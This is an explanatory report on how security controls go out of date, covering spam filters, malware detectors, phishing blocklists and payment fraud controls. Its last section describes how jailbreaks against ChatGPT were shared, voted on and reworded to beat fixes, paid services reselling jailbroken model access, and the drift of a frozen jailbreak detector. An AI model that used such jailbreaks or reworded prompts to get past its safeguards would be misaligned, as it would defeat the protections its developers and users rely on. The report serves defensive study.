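In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam tested fixed rules and learning filters on the same 49,086 messages, all the mail one person received from August 2003 to March 2004, in the order it arrived. After each classification, the researchers gave the filter the correct answer, which the learning filters could use on the next message.

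One study tested SpamAssassin's fixed rules separately from its learning component. By the study's fitted estimates, the rules alone missed 7.7 percent of spam at the start and 11.4 percent eight months later. The learning component started with no training, and its miss rate fell from 2.5 percent to 1.7 percent.

| SpamAssassin 2.63 | Spam missed | Legitimate mail wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
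| Fixed rules only | 9.49% | 0.19% |
| Learning component only | 2.10% | 0.17% |
| Both, with corrections | 1.51% | 0.07% |

The fixed rules were clearly worse, but they still improved the combined filter. None of the five other learning filters got worse over the eight months, though SpamBayes hardly improved and missed almost 6 percent of spam throughout.

The test probably favours learning somewhat, because real users don't correct every mistake at once, and some never do. When SpamAssassin had to train itself on the verdicts of its own rules, it missed 7.5 percent of spam overall, although it improved a great deal during the test. The test also left out the deliberately misleading examples that attackers can send to corrupt a learning filter. The decay of the fixed rules is uncertain too. Cormack and Lynam used the version current in February 2004, six months into the data, so its developers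 could have seen some of the earlier spam when they wrote the rules.

Part of the advantage may come from learning at all, and only part from continuing to learn. To separate the two, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained a filter on a single month of mail and tested it on later mail without further training, in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* ("ham" is legitimate email). Their main measure was the probability that the filter rates a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message.

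In one person's mailbox, this error was 0.02 percent with training data from the month before, and between 0.1 and 0.2 percent with data six or seven months old. In another mailbox, it rose only from about 0.015 to 0.025 percent over some ten months, a difference well within the margin of error. Updates helped, but the filter lost accuracy without them more slowly than many people had assumed. The updates also had to include both new spam and new legitimate mail. When the researchers combined new spam with old legitimate mail, the filter learned to recognise recent messages by details such as dates and wrongly flagged far more legitimate mail.

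Fixed filters held up less well at Hotmail. Its first filter learned from the mail of 20 users, and Microsoft left it unchanged for many months while words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam. Once such filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid. By 2007, Heckerman and his co-authors reported that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. More than 100,000 volunteers a day were labelling messages for Hotmail by then. A private mailbox faces mostly drift, whereas Hotmail also faced people who were testing its filter, which may explain much of the difference.

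Filters that were updated regularly seem to have roughly kept pace with spam. An undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, found no substantial change in SpamAssassin's effectiveness over two years in which both the filter and the spam evolved. Heckerman and his co-authors couldn't tell whether spam was getting harder to detect or spammers were just rotating among known tricks.

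### Spam written by language models

Spammers can now easily reword their messages. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51 percent of the spam in their data. The figure was 14 percent for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get money. The emails came from the security company Barracuda and went back to February 2022. The researchers assumed that people had written the messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and tested their detector on them to see how often it wrongly attributed a text to AI (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025).

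The senders used the models to polish their English and to produce several versions of the same message. Both make spam harder to catch with a fixed rule that depends on a misspelling or an exact phrase. Even so, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, who co-wrote the study, wasn't worried about AI-written spam as long as it remains text.

Phishing e-mails imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compares 41,333 phishing e-mails generated by a language model with legitimate mail, using a score for how similar two texts are. The generated e-mails were closer to legitimate mail than older phishing was. That should make them harder to catch with rules about wording, but the researchers generated these e-mails themselves, and the similarity score doesn't measure how many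 such rules would miss.

Filters still use both methods. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) notes that some rules stay the same while others need frequent updates, and reports a 99.9 percent detection rate for Google's learning filters. It also says that few researchers have studied how well filters based on language models resist attacks.

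A language model can rewrite the body of a message, but this doesn't change which computer sends it or the path it takes. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained their filter on headers alone, it did almost as well as when trained on whole messages, while a filter trained only on the body did worst. They suggested that the body changes faster than the headers. If that is still true, language models will weaken fixed rules about wording more than fixed rules about how a message was sent.

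## What do malware and phishing show?

A spammer has to keep a disguised message readable, but someone who writes malware, software meant to do harm, can rearrange much of a program without changing what it does. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2026) cite a count of about 450,000 new malicious programs a day from the testing institute AV-TEST. Defenders have three main ways of recognising malware and the websites that criminals use, and all three go out of date unless someone keeps updating them.

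A signature identifies malware by a pattern in the file. The strictest signatures use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing a single bit changes the hash, so a hash matches only exact copies. YARA, a widely used rule language, is more flexible because an analyst can list pieces of text or code and state which combination a file must contain. *Assessing the Effectiveness of YARA Rules for Signature-Based Malware Detection and Classification* (Lockett, 2021) tested both methods on 15 well-known samples and 15 recent ones. Hashes caught all the well-known samples and none of the recent ones, while public YARA rules caught 12 of the well-known samples and 5 of the recent ones. The test was very small, and the perfect score for hashes means little because the hash database already contained the well-known samples.

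A learned classifier finds its own pattern in examples. Drebin, the Android detector mentioned earlier, records which permissions an app requests, which system functions it calls and many other features. Training gives each feature a weight based on how well it helps separate malware from legitimate apps, and Drebin labels an app as malware if the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold. A related detector, DeepDrebin, feeds the same features into a neural network. Both can catch new malware that resembles older malware.

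A blocklist is a list of addresses known to be harmful. Browsers check websites against lists such as Google Safe Browsing and warn the user of a match. A site can't be listed until somebody finds it, and a criminal can put the same page up again at a new address.

### Detectors trained in 2014

Kan and colleagues applied their rules for dated tests to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malware. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on the apps from 2014, froze them, and tested them on each of the next 48 months. Scores were up to about half lower than with mixed dates, as noted earlier. The average F1 score, calculated as AUT, fell as follows:

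| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The decline was uneven. Drebin averaged about 0.75 in each of the first three quarters of 2015, then 0.62 in the fourth and 0.50 in the first quarter of 2016. A company that checked its frozen detector after nine months would have seen little reason to update it. Drebin also made two kinds of error, missing malware and raising false alarms. In an average month of the first two years, it missed 51 percent of the malware, and 15 percent of the apps it flagged were not malicious. Over all four years, those averages were 61 and 25 percent.

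Kan and colleagues then retrained the detectors every month. In one version, analysts labelled every new app. In the others, they labelled only the apps whose classifications were least certain, a method called active learning.

| Apps labelled over four years | Drebin, AUT | DeepDrebin, AUT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1,993 (1%) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10,052 (5%) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 20,127 (10%) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
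| 50,355 (25%) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 201,490 (all) | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1 percent of the apps achieved nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, 1,993 labels would take 25 days of work spread over four years, whereas labelling everything would take more than 50 working days every month. Setting doubtful apps aside for manual review, without retraining, raised Drebin's AUT only to 0.54 and left 29,391 apps in quarantine.

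The gains from retraining are probably somewhat exaggerated, because many of the labels came from antivirus verdicts that had already had years to settle.

Kan and colleagues found much less drift outside Android. A detector for Windows programs, trained on three months of data from 2017, had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its scores fell in early 2018 and then levelled off. That fall may be partly due to the dataset, EMBER, whose makers deliberately included harder-to-catch malware for 2018. A detector for malicious PDF files scored 0.97 over ten weeks in 2012, which may be too short a period for drift to appear. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android does. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* also reports smaller swings on Windows than on Android, but its Windows data came from EMBER too, so the two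 findings are only partly independent.

Many malicious programs generate long lists of internet addresses for contacting their operators, and defenders train detectors to tell these from ordinary addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three such detectors on data up to 2025. The miss rates of all three rose sharply as the gap between the training year and the test year widened.

### The choice of data

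How fast a detector decays also depends on which collection of apps researchers use. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study that named "Temporal Luck", compared two collections of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both follow the rules for dated tests, and the comparison covered the same years, 2014 to 2018. When the researchers trained Drebin on one year and tested it on the next, its AUT averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. Transcendent seems to be the collection that Kan and colleagues used, since both contain exactly 259,230 apps, so their detectors might have held up better on other data.

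One possible reason for the gap is that APIGraph counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while Transcendent required four. Malware flagged by 15 programs is presumably easier to catch. But when Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of four, the AUT of another detector fell only from 0.84 to 0.83.

The source of the apps can matter far more. In APIGraph, nearly all the legitimate apps came from Google Play and most of the malware came from the VirusShare archive, so a detector could do well just by telling the two sources apart. To see how large this effect could be, Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on legitimate apps from one group of app stores and malware from another. Its F1 score was 0.90 on new apps drawn from the stores in the same way, but 0.08 when they swapped the stores for the test apps.

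How a study dates its apps can hide decay. Transcendent dates each app by a timestamp inside the file, which may be much earlier than the app's release. The researchers re-sorted the apps by approximate publication date, trained five detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from the next two years. The scores of all five declined through 2017 and the first half of 2018, although they had looked stable under the old dates. A decay rate measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector used elsewhere needs retraining.

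Retraining can even make a detector worse. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) compares detectors trained on a single year with detectors retrained on all the data accumulated so far, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. For apps run on real phones, the average results were:

| What the detector examines | Trained on one year | Retrained on accumulated data |
|---|---|---|
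| Contents of the app, such as requested permissions | 86.1% correct | 87.4% correct |
| Behaviour of the running app | 78.2% correct | 69.3% correct |

Apps run on simulated phones showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that old samples can dilute what a detector learns about recent ones. But retraining on only the latest three years gave 68.8 percent for behaviour, so old samples can't be the whole explanation.

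None of these tests separates drift from adaptation. Chow and colleagues cite earlier work showing that new malware families caused most of the drift in Transcendent, but a new family may have a new purpose, a new way to avoid detection, or both. Malware writers do adapt. According to *Trident* (2026), earlier research found that they often submit drafts to public services such as VirusTotal, which scans a file with many antivirus programs, and revise them until no program detects them. Routine retraining may not help much against this. In *REPLICANT* (2026), retraining on new samples recovered accuracy but barely reduced deliberate evasion unless the training data also included evasive samples.

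### Rules that anyone can update

YARA rules should avoid some of these difficulties, because an analyst can write one on the day a new threat appears, without retraining anything, and publish it for everyone to use. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) examined how people maintain and share these rules. It used copies of 1,853 public GitHub repositories (shared project folders), made in July 2025. They held 8.4 million rules, but most were duplicates or near-duplicates, and only about 94,400 were distinct.

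The median repository had not changed for 782 days, and fewer than a third had changed in the past year. People usually copy rules into their own repositories instead of linking to the originals, so the copies don't receive the author's later corrections.

The researchers also measured how long rules took to spread. The median time between a rule's first publication and its appearance in a repository that copied it was 1,525 days, or 4.2 years. This is the age of rules when people copy them, so a long lag may not mean that the repository's owner was slow. Someone who started a repository in 2024 and filled it with rules from 2014 would add ten-year lags on the first day. The change records also cover whole files, which can make the lag for an individual rule look longer than it was.

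Some publishers kept up. The security company ReversingLabs' collection had no lag, while another collection, with more than 2.4 million rules, lagged by more than eight years on average.

Copying also keeps bad rules in circulation. One widely shared rule looks for a common data encoding that legitimate programs also use. It ran slowly and produced 1,337 false alarms in the researchers' tests.

For 14 malware families, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues measured the "mean time to first rule", the time from public disclosure to the first public rule naming the family. WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment, had a rule on the day it was disclosed. Sunburst, a much-publicised attack through a software supplier, had one within two days, and the ransomware BlackCat within 79. But Emotet took 1,236 days and AgentTesla 1,476. QakBot, which began as a program for stealing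 banking details and was later used to install other malware on victims' computers, took 4,589 days, more than twelve years.

The researchers chose these families to contrast famous attacks with stealthy ones, so the figures don't give a typical delay. They found the first rules by searching for family names in filenames and in the notes accompanying changes. They could have missed a rule under another name or one buried in a large upload. Antivirus companies also have private rules, so QakBot's victims may have had some protection long before a public rule appeared.

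Even so, rules that could be updated daily are static in practice if an organisation downloads a neglected collection of them and never replaces it.

### Phishing sites and blocklists

Phishing attacks are so short that warnings can come late even when good blocklists change constantly. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed attacks from the first victim's visit to the last, using the records left when many fake PayPal pages loaded logos or other files from PayPal's own servers. The average attack lasted 21 hours, and *Sunrise to Sunset* reports that anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first visit. Browser warnings took effect seven hours after detection, according to PhishingBox's *New Research Finds That 7.42 Percent of Victims Who Visit Phishing Sites Supply Their Credentials*. On these averages, the warnings came 16 hours into the attack.

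Avanan's *New Research Underscores Importance of Prevention-Based Security* reports that more than a third of the visits happened after detection, so somewhat less than two thirds came before it. The share that came before the browser warnings must have been higher, since the warnings started later. Only about one visitor in 13 entered their login details, according to the title of PhishingBox's summary.

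A criminal can also replace a blocked phishing site with a new one. Suppose each site works for 16 hours before browsers block it, and the next one goes up an hour later. The exposure share is then 16/17, or 94 percent, even though the blocklist catches every site. To bring the share below half, defenders would have to block each site in less than an hour or make it much harder to set up the next one.

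The averages hide large differences between attacks. Oest and colleagues found that a small number of campaigns accounted for 89 percent of victims, so detecting those few sooner would help far more people than a small improvement for all campaigns. The data also covered only PayPal, and only 39.1 percent of the known phishing hostnames that targeted it. *7 Days Later* (2025), a more recent study of phishing sites, points out the restriction to PayPal and says that phishing sites seem to last from hours to several weeks.

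*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median detection time of 42.4 days and a mean of 277.3 days for phishing domains on the blocklist of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. These figures aren't comparable with the nine hours above, because a domain can exist for months before anyone uses it in an attack.

The delay between one blocklist and another is easier to interpret. Phishing.Database added domains a median of 64.4 days after they appeared on the association's list, and Phishunt.io added them a median of 930.8 days later than the association. As with YARA rules, someone had already identified the threat, but users of the other lists didn't benefit until much later, often long after an attack like those on PayPal would have ended.

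Reporting malicious sites helps, but many are still not on browser blocklists a week later. *ReDence* (2026), which presents a system for detecting online scams, reported 4,042 confirmed malicious sites to four browser-protection services and to the sites' hosting companies. Google Safe Browsing covered 16.3 percent of the sites before the reports and 33.0 percent a week later. The best of the four services, Norton Safe Web, rose from 20.1 to 46.1 percent. The share of sites that were offline also rose that week, from 17.7 to 41.3 percent, and the services may have seen no need to list sites that were already gone.

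Coverage also depended on the type of scam. Google Safe Browsing caught 44.1 percent of the sites that tried to steal login details, but only 7.9 percent of the others. This gives scammers a good reason to switch from stealing login details to other fraud, though the figures don't show how many have.

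## Did fixed controls stop payment fraud or move it elsewhere?

Banks publish their fraud losses by type, and in Britain the figures go back more than two decades. This makes displacement easier to track than it is with phishing sites. When a new control makes one kind of fraud harder, anyone can check whether another kind grew at the same time, though finding out why is more difficult.

### Chip cards in Britain

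Bank cards used to store their details only on a magnetic stripe, which a criminal could copy onto a blank card. A chip is much harder to forge because it authenticates itself with a new cryptographic calculation for each payment. British banks introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2006, and customers began typing a PIN in shops instead of signing. The technical standard, EMV, is named after Europay, MasterCard and Visa. The standard is close to a static rule, since even a known flaw in the protocol would take years of negotiation to fix properly, according to Anderson and Murdoch's *EMV* (2014).

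Chips were meant to stop counterfeit fraud, the use of copied cards. They do almost nothing about card-not-present fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post. These are the industry's figures for losses on British cards, in millions of pounds:

| Year | Counterfeit | Card-not-present |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 |
| 2006 | 98.6 | 212.7 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 |
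| 2010 | 47.6 | 226.9 |
| 2012 | 42.1 | 245.8 |
| 2016 | 36.9 | 432.3 |
| 2018 | 16.3 | 506.4 |
| 2021 | 4.7 | 412.5 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 |

The figures up to 2008 come from Electronic Payments International, those for 2010 from PYMNTS, those for 2012 from Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, and the rest from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

Counterfeit losses were higher in 2008, with chip and PIN fully in place, than in 2004. Anderson and Murdoch attribute this to customers typing their PINs in shops. Customers had previously used PINs only at cash machines, but now a criminal could tamper with a shop's card terminal to record both the PIN and the card details. Most British chips also held a copy of the magnetic stripe data, so the criminal could make a stripe card and withdraw cash from any machine that still accepted one.

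Losses on face-to-face purchases in British shops fell by two thirds between 2004 and 2007, from £218.8 million to £73 million, while criminals used copies of British cards in countries without chip terminals. The lasting decline in counterfeit fraud began only in 2009, and the industry attributes it to the spread of chip terminals outside Britain, as Light Blue Touchpaper reports. Counterfeit losses in 2025 were 97 percent below their 2008 peak.

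Card-not-present losses more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Anderson and Murdoch say that criminals responded to chip cards by moving online, which would be displacement. But between 2001 and 2008, according to the payments association APACS, card-not-present losses rose by 243 percent while online shopping rose by 524 percent (Electronic Payments International gives both figures). Since fraud grew more slowly than online shopping, losses might have risen considerably even without chip cards.

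The fall in reported fraud losses after 2008 is also hard to interpret. Banks had begun asking online shoppers for a password, and the industry credited this for the fall. At the same time, some banks changed their terms to make customers liable for payments confirmed with the password. The official figures exclude losses that banks refuse to refund, so according to Light Blue Touchpaper, part of the fall may just be losses passed on to customers.

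Any fraud that moved online didn't cancel out the gains. Card fraud cost 0.14 percent of card spending in 2004, 0.12 percent in 2008 and 0.057 percent in 2025. Losses in pounds stayed high even as the rate fell, because people spend far more by card than they used to.

### Chip cards in the United States

American banks adopted chips about a decade later, and the change was fast enough to show up within a year. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, used a Federal Reserve survey of card networks:

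| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending authenticated by chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit fraud | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

We can use the last two rows to account for the growth of online shopping. If both rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, increased spending alone would have brought in-person and remote fraud to about $3.8 billion each in 2016. In-person fraud was actually about $0.9 billion lower and remote fraud about $0.8 billion higher, roughly what we would expect if all the fraud prevented in person had become remote fraud.

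The rise in remote fraud as chip cards spread may still be partly a coincidence, because remote fraud was already getting worse before many Americans had the cards. On debit cards, it rose from about $9.87 to $16.31 per $10,000 between 2012 and 2015, according to a separate survey of banks. Gerdes and colleagues suggest that online criminals were also growing in number and skill, and they caution against inferring much from two years of data.

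The longer record for debit cards is discouraging. According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, fraud losses at the larger banks rose from $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 to about $17.60 in 2023. Card-not-present fraud made up 54.3 percent of the 2023 losses. Counterfeit fraud still made up 17.5 percent, compared with less than 1 percent of British card losses in 2025. Anderson and Murdoch had warned American banks to expect many attacks with tampered terminals until they could stop accepting the magnetic stripe.

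### Two-factor checks in Europe

The European Union tried to secure the remote channel as well. Its revised Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the code must also be tied to the exact amount and recipient, so a thief can't reuse it for a different payment.

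Small contactless payments and payments to recipients the customer has listed as trusted are exempt from the check. A payment provider may also skip it for remote payments that its own analysis rates as low-risk, if its overall fraud rate is low enough. The ceiling is 0.13 percent for card payments of up to €100 and 0.01 percent for those of up to €500. The directive's requirement is therefore largely prescriptive but includes a small performance-based standard.

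Criminals exploit the exemptions from strong authentication for contactless payments and trusted recipients, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. In 2024, small contactless payments made up 79 percent of card transactions without strong authentication.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* compared payments with and without strong authentication. Card payments with it generally had lower fraud rates than those without it. Credit transfers, which send money directly from one account to another, had higher fraud rates with it. This is probably because providers use strong authentication on riskier transfers and exempt the safest ones, so simply comparing the two groups can't measure how much it helps.

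The fraud rate for card payments was about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply, than when the payment was domestic. The EBA and ECB take this as a sign that the requirement works. But domestic payments include everyday purchases in shops, and the fraud rate for remote card payments was 13 times the rate for in-person ones. If payments to distant countries are more often remote, that difference alone could explain much of the gap. The data also begin in 2022, after the requirement had taken effect, so they can't show what happened when it was introduced.

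Cross-border payments are a weak point in Britain too. Which?, the consumer organisation, reports that overseas firms processed 75 percent of the card-not-present fraud linked to online sales in 2024, though "overseas" includes European countries with the same two-factor rule.

The clearest change in Europe is that criminals increasingly manipulate customers into making the fraudulent payment themselves. Credit transfer fraud grew by 24 percent in 2024, to €2.5 billion. Manipulation accounted for the whole increase, rising from about €1.3 billion (65 percent of the total) to about €1.85 billion (74 percent), while all other credit transfer fraud fell slightly. Two-factor checks can't stop this kind of fraud, because the real customer passes the check. In a press release on the findings, the EBA (2025) said that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but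 that the new ones will need other measures.

UK Finance reports that criminals also trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send as a second factor, then use them to make a purchase or register the victim's card in a digital wallet. Card-not-present fraud cases in Britain rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits the passcodes with lowering the average loss, but criminals appear to have made up for it by stealing from more victims.

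### The $10,000 threshold

Sometimes only a dollar threshold separates the transactions a control covers from those it doesn't. Since the early 1970s, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 in cash can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. This practice, known as structuring, became common enough that Congress made it a crime in 1986.

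Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, began making cash withdrawals of $50,000 in 2010 to pay for another man's silence. Bank staff questioned him about them in April 2012. From that July he kept each withdrawal under $10,000, eventually taking out $952,000 in at least 106 instalments of about $9,000 each. He pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015. Because the change came soon after the bank's questions, it was adaptation rather than drift, but a single case can't show how many people do the same.

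Splitting payments produces runs of transactions just under $10,000. Banks search for these runs, which look suspicious in the same way that the spelling "V1agra" does. The threshold still catches people who don't know about it or don't bother to avoid it, and those who do avoid it have to do extra work and risk prosecution.

Inflation has meanwhile made the fixed threshold stricter without anyone amending it. Prices have risen more than sevenfold since the early 1970s, so the rule now applies to much smaller sums in real terms and produces many more reports on ordinary customers.

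### Hand-written rules and retrained models

Banks also screen payments with rules and models that they can change themselves. A hand-written rule might block any foreign purchase over £500. A criminal with a few stolen cards can find that limit by trial and error, then spend £490. Like the learned malware detectors, a fraud model combines many signs, such as the amount, the shop and the time since the last purchase. It has no single limit to discover, but it too becomes less accurate without retraining.

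The average British card fraud fell from £300 per card to £132. A rule or model from 2016 that relied heavily on large amounts would have been much less suited to the smaller frauds. A retrained model could learn that smaller purchases had become riskier, but someone would have to rewrite a hand-written rule, and simply lowering its limit would block many honest shoppers.

Models that adjust to each customer have a different weakness because they can also learn from a thief's spending. In 2009, Michelle Weatherhead of the payments software company ACI Worldwide described systems that learn how often a person travels, where they shop and how much they spend, and flag payments that don't fit. She warned that unless banks notice a stolen account immediately, the thief's spending becomes part of the profile and starts to look normal, Electronic Payments International reported.

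The correct labels for retraining can take even longer to arrive than antivirus verdicts on apps. A cardholder may spot a strange purchase within days, but UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they were defrauded. Until then, a retrained model would learn that such payments are safe. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

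Despite these difficulties, British banks' card defences seem to have improved somewhat. They stopped 61 percent of attempted card fraud by value in 2016, 65 percent in 2023 and 69 percent in 2025, based on UK Finance's figures for prevented and actual losses. The figures cover the combined effect of models, passcodes and every other control, so they can't show how much retraining contributed. If a criminal tries the same card five times, the prevented total may also count all five attempts.

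### Making banks pay for scams

Authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, cost people in Britain £576.4 million in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before. It has also changed in response to controls, or at least alongside them. Banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the account, which helps when a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies new account details. Scams of this kind, where the money goes to someone other than the intended recipient, fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. A name check can't stop scams in which the victim pays the person they meant to pay, such as a fake investment adviser, because the name is correct. Those scams rose by 35 percent in 2025.

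AI probably contributes to the growth. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say criminals use AI to write convincing impersonation scams and create deepfakes for opening accounts. BioCatch recorded a 62 percent rise in scam attempts across nine British financial institutions in 2025, while older methods such as malware declined. The foreword doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't, so AI's share of the rise is unknown.

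In October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began requiring payment firms to reimburse eligible victims of these scams. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money share the cost. The requirement replaced a voluntary code (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). It sets who bears the loss but not how firms must prevent it, so a bank that finds a better way to spot scams can use it without waiting for a rule change. In the EU, by contrast, customers bore about 85 percent of losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024.

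In Britain, firms reimbursed 88 percent of the money lost in cases covered by the reimbursement rule from October 2024 to March 2026, a total of £316 million (PSR, 2026). They closed 82 percent of claims within five business days. UK Finance put the reimbursement rate for 2024 at 61 percent, but the two rates cover different sets of cases (Plenitude Consulting, *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard*, 2026).

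The rule may also reduce fraud, but this is less certain. An evaluation commissioned by the PSR found that losses sent over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant bank transfers, fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year (Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*). This seems to contradict the 19 percent increase that UK Finance reported, partly because the two sources date scams differently. The PSR points out that the evaluation dates a scam by when the victim paid, whereas UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. Some of the losses UK Finance recorded in 2025 therefore came from scams that began before the rule.

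But the evaluation covers only the first year and draws no conclusions about long-running scams, where losses grew most. Victims hadn't yet reported many of these scams when the researchers collected the data in December 2025 (Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation*). Investment scams alone made up 38 percent of authorised losses that year. The 21 percent fall is good evidence about scams that people discover quickly, but the effect on long-running ones will take longer to establish.

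Early figures didn't show the surge in claims that some critics had feared. These critics thought customers might take less care if they expected a refund, or invent scams to get one. Customers made about 46,000 claims in the rule's first three months, against a previous quarterly average of 56,000, according to Vixio's *UK's Payment Systems Regulator Hails Promising Start*. The new count left out scams from before the start date, so the comparison exaggerates the drop. In the first quarter of 2026, firms closed about 58,400 reimbursable claims, 6 percent fewer than two quarters earlier. They have rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer took too little care, which could mean that most customers are careful or that carelessness is hard to prove.

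The banks' main objection is that they pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. UK Finance says that 66 percent of authorised fraud cases begin online and another 17 percent through phone networks, yet only payment firms have to reimburse victims. It also argues that reimbursement doesn't stop the fraud, since the criminals still keep the money. This overlooks that the cost of reimbursement gives banks a reason to block payments, but a bank sees a scam only at its last step. A social media company could remove the fake advertisement before anyone responds to it, but the British rule gives it no financial reason to.

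## How quickly does a frozen jailbreak detector go out of date?

A jailbreak is text, so anyone can copy it and keep using it until the developer fixes the weakness. In 2023 people shared jailbreaks openly, and the dates on their posts let researchers test a frozen detector on newer attacks, as others had done with spam and malware.

### Sharing and voting

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Most came from Reddit, the chat service Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active shared 36 over 250 days.

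On the website JailbreakChat, users voted for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and the site listed the most popular first. A newcomer could copy the top prompt without knowing why it worked.

New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One group of related prompts took 109 days, apparently because the Discord users who shared it asked each other to keep it off public sites. A public post can therefore appear months after a jailbreak's first use.

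Most jailbreaks didn't spread far. Shen and colleagues sorted them into 131 groups of similar texts, and about nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. These small groups lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger ones.

OpenAI was also fixing weaknesses, and after it released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, more than 70 percent of the tested jailbreaks worked less than 10 percent of the time. But the fix depended heavily on exact wording. The most effective prompts worked 48 percent of the time on the new version, and 86 percent of the time after the researchers changed one word in ten. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released updates. This could mean that jailbreak writers were adapting, though three months are too few to be sure.

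People still share jailbreaks in online communities, where Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, collected 198 attacks and other weaknesses between January and May 2025. They found that attacks on one model often didn't work on another. There is now a paid market too. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports that a subscription service called Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok on the open web. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes another subscription service, which can write malware. A seller who depends on a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, so defenders who watch only public forums will probably miss some of the most useful ones.

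### Nine months without an update

*JailbreaksOverTime* combines 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 ordinary requests, all dated between February and December 2023. The researchers trained a small language model on the first month of data to tell them apart, then tested it unchanged on the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

They also tested two copies retrained every week. One learned from correct labels, which would be far too expensive in practice because people would have to read every prompt. The other learned from its own labels, right or wrong, and needed no hand labelling after the first month.

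| Detector, at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.3% |

The frozen detector's 4.2 percent is an average over the whole test, which is why it is lower than the 5.5 percent at the end. It is also less certain than the other two figures, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

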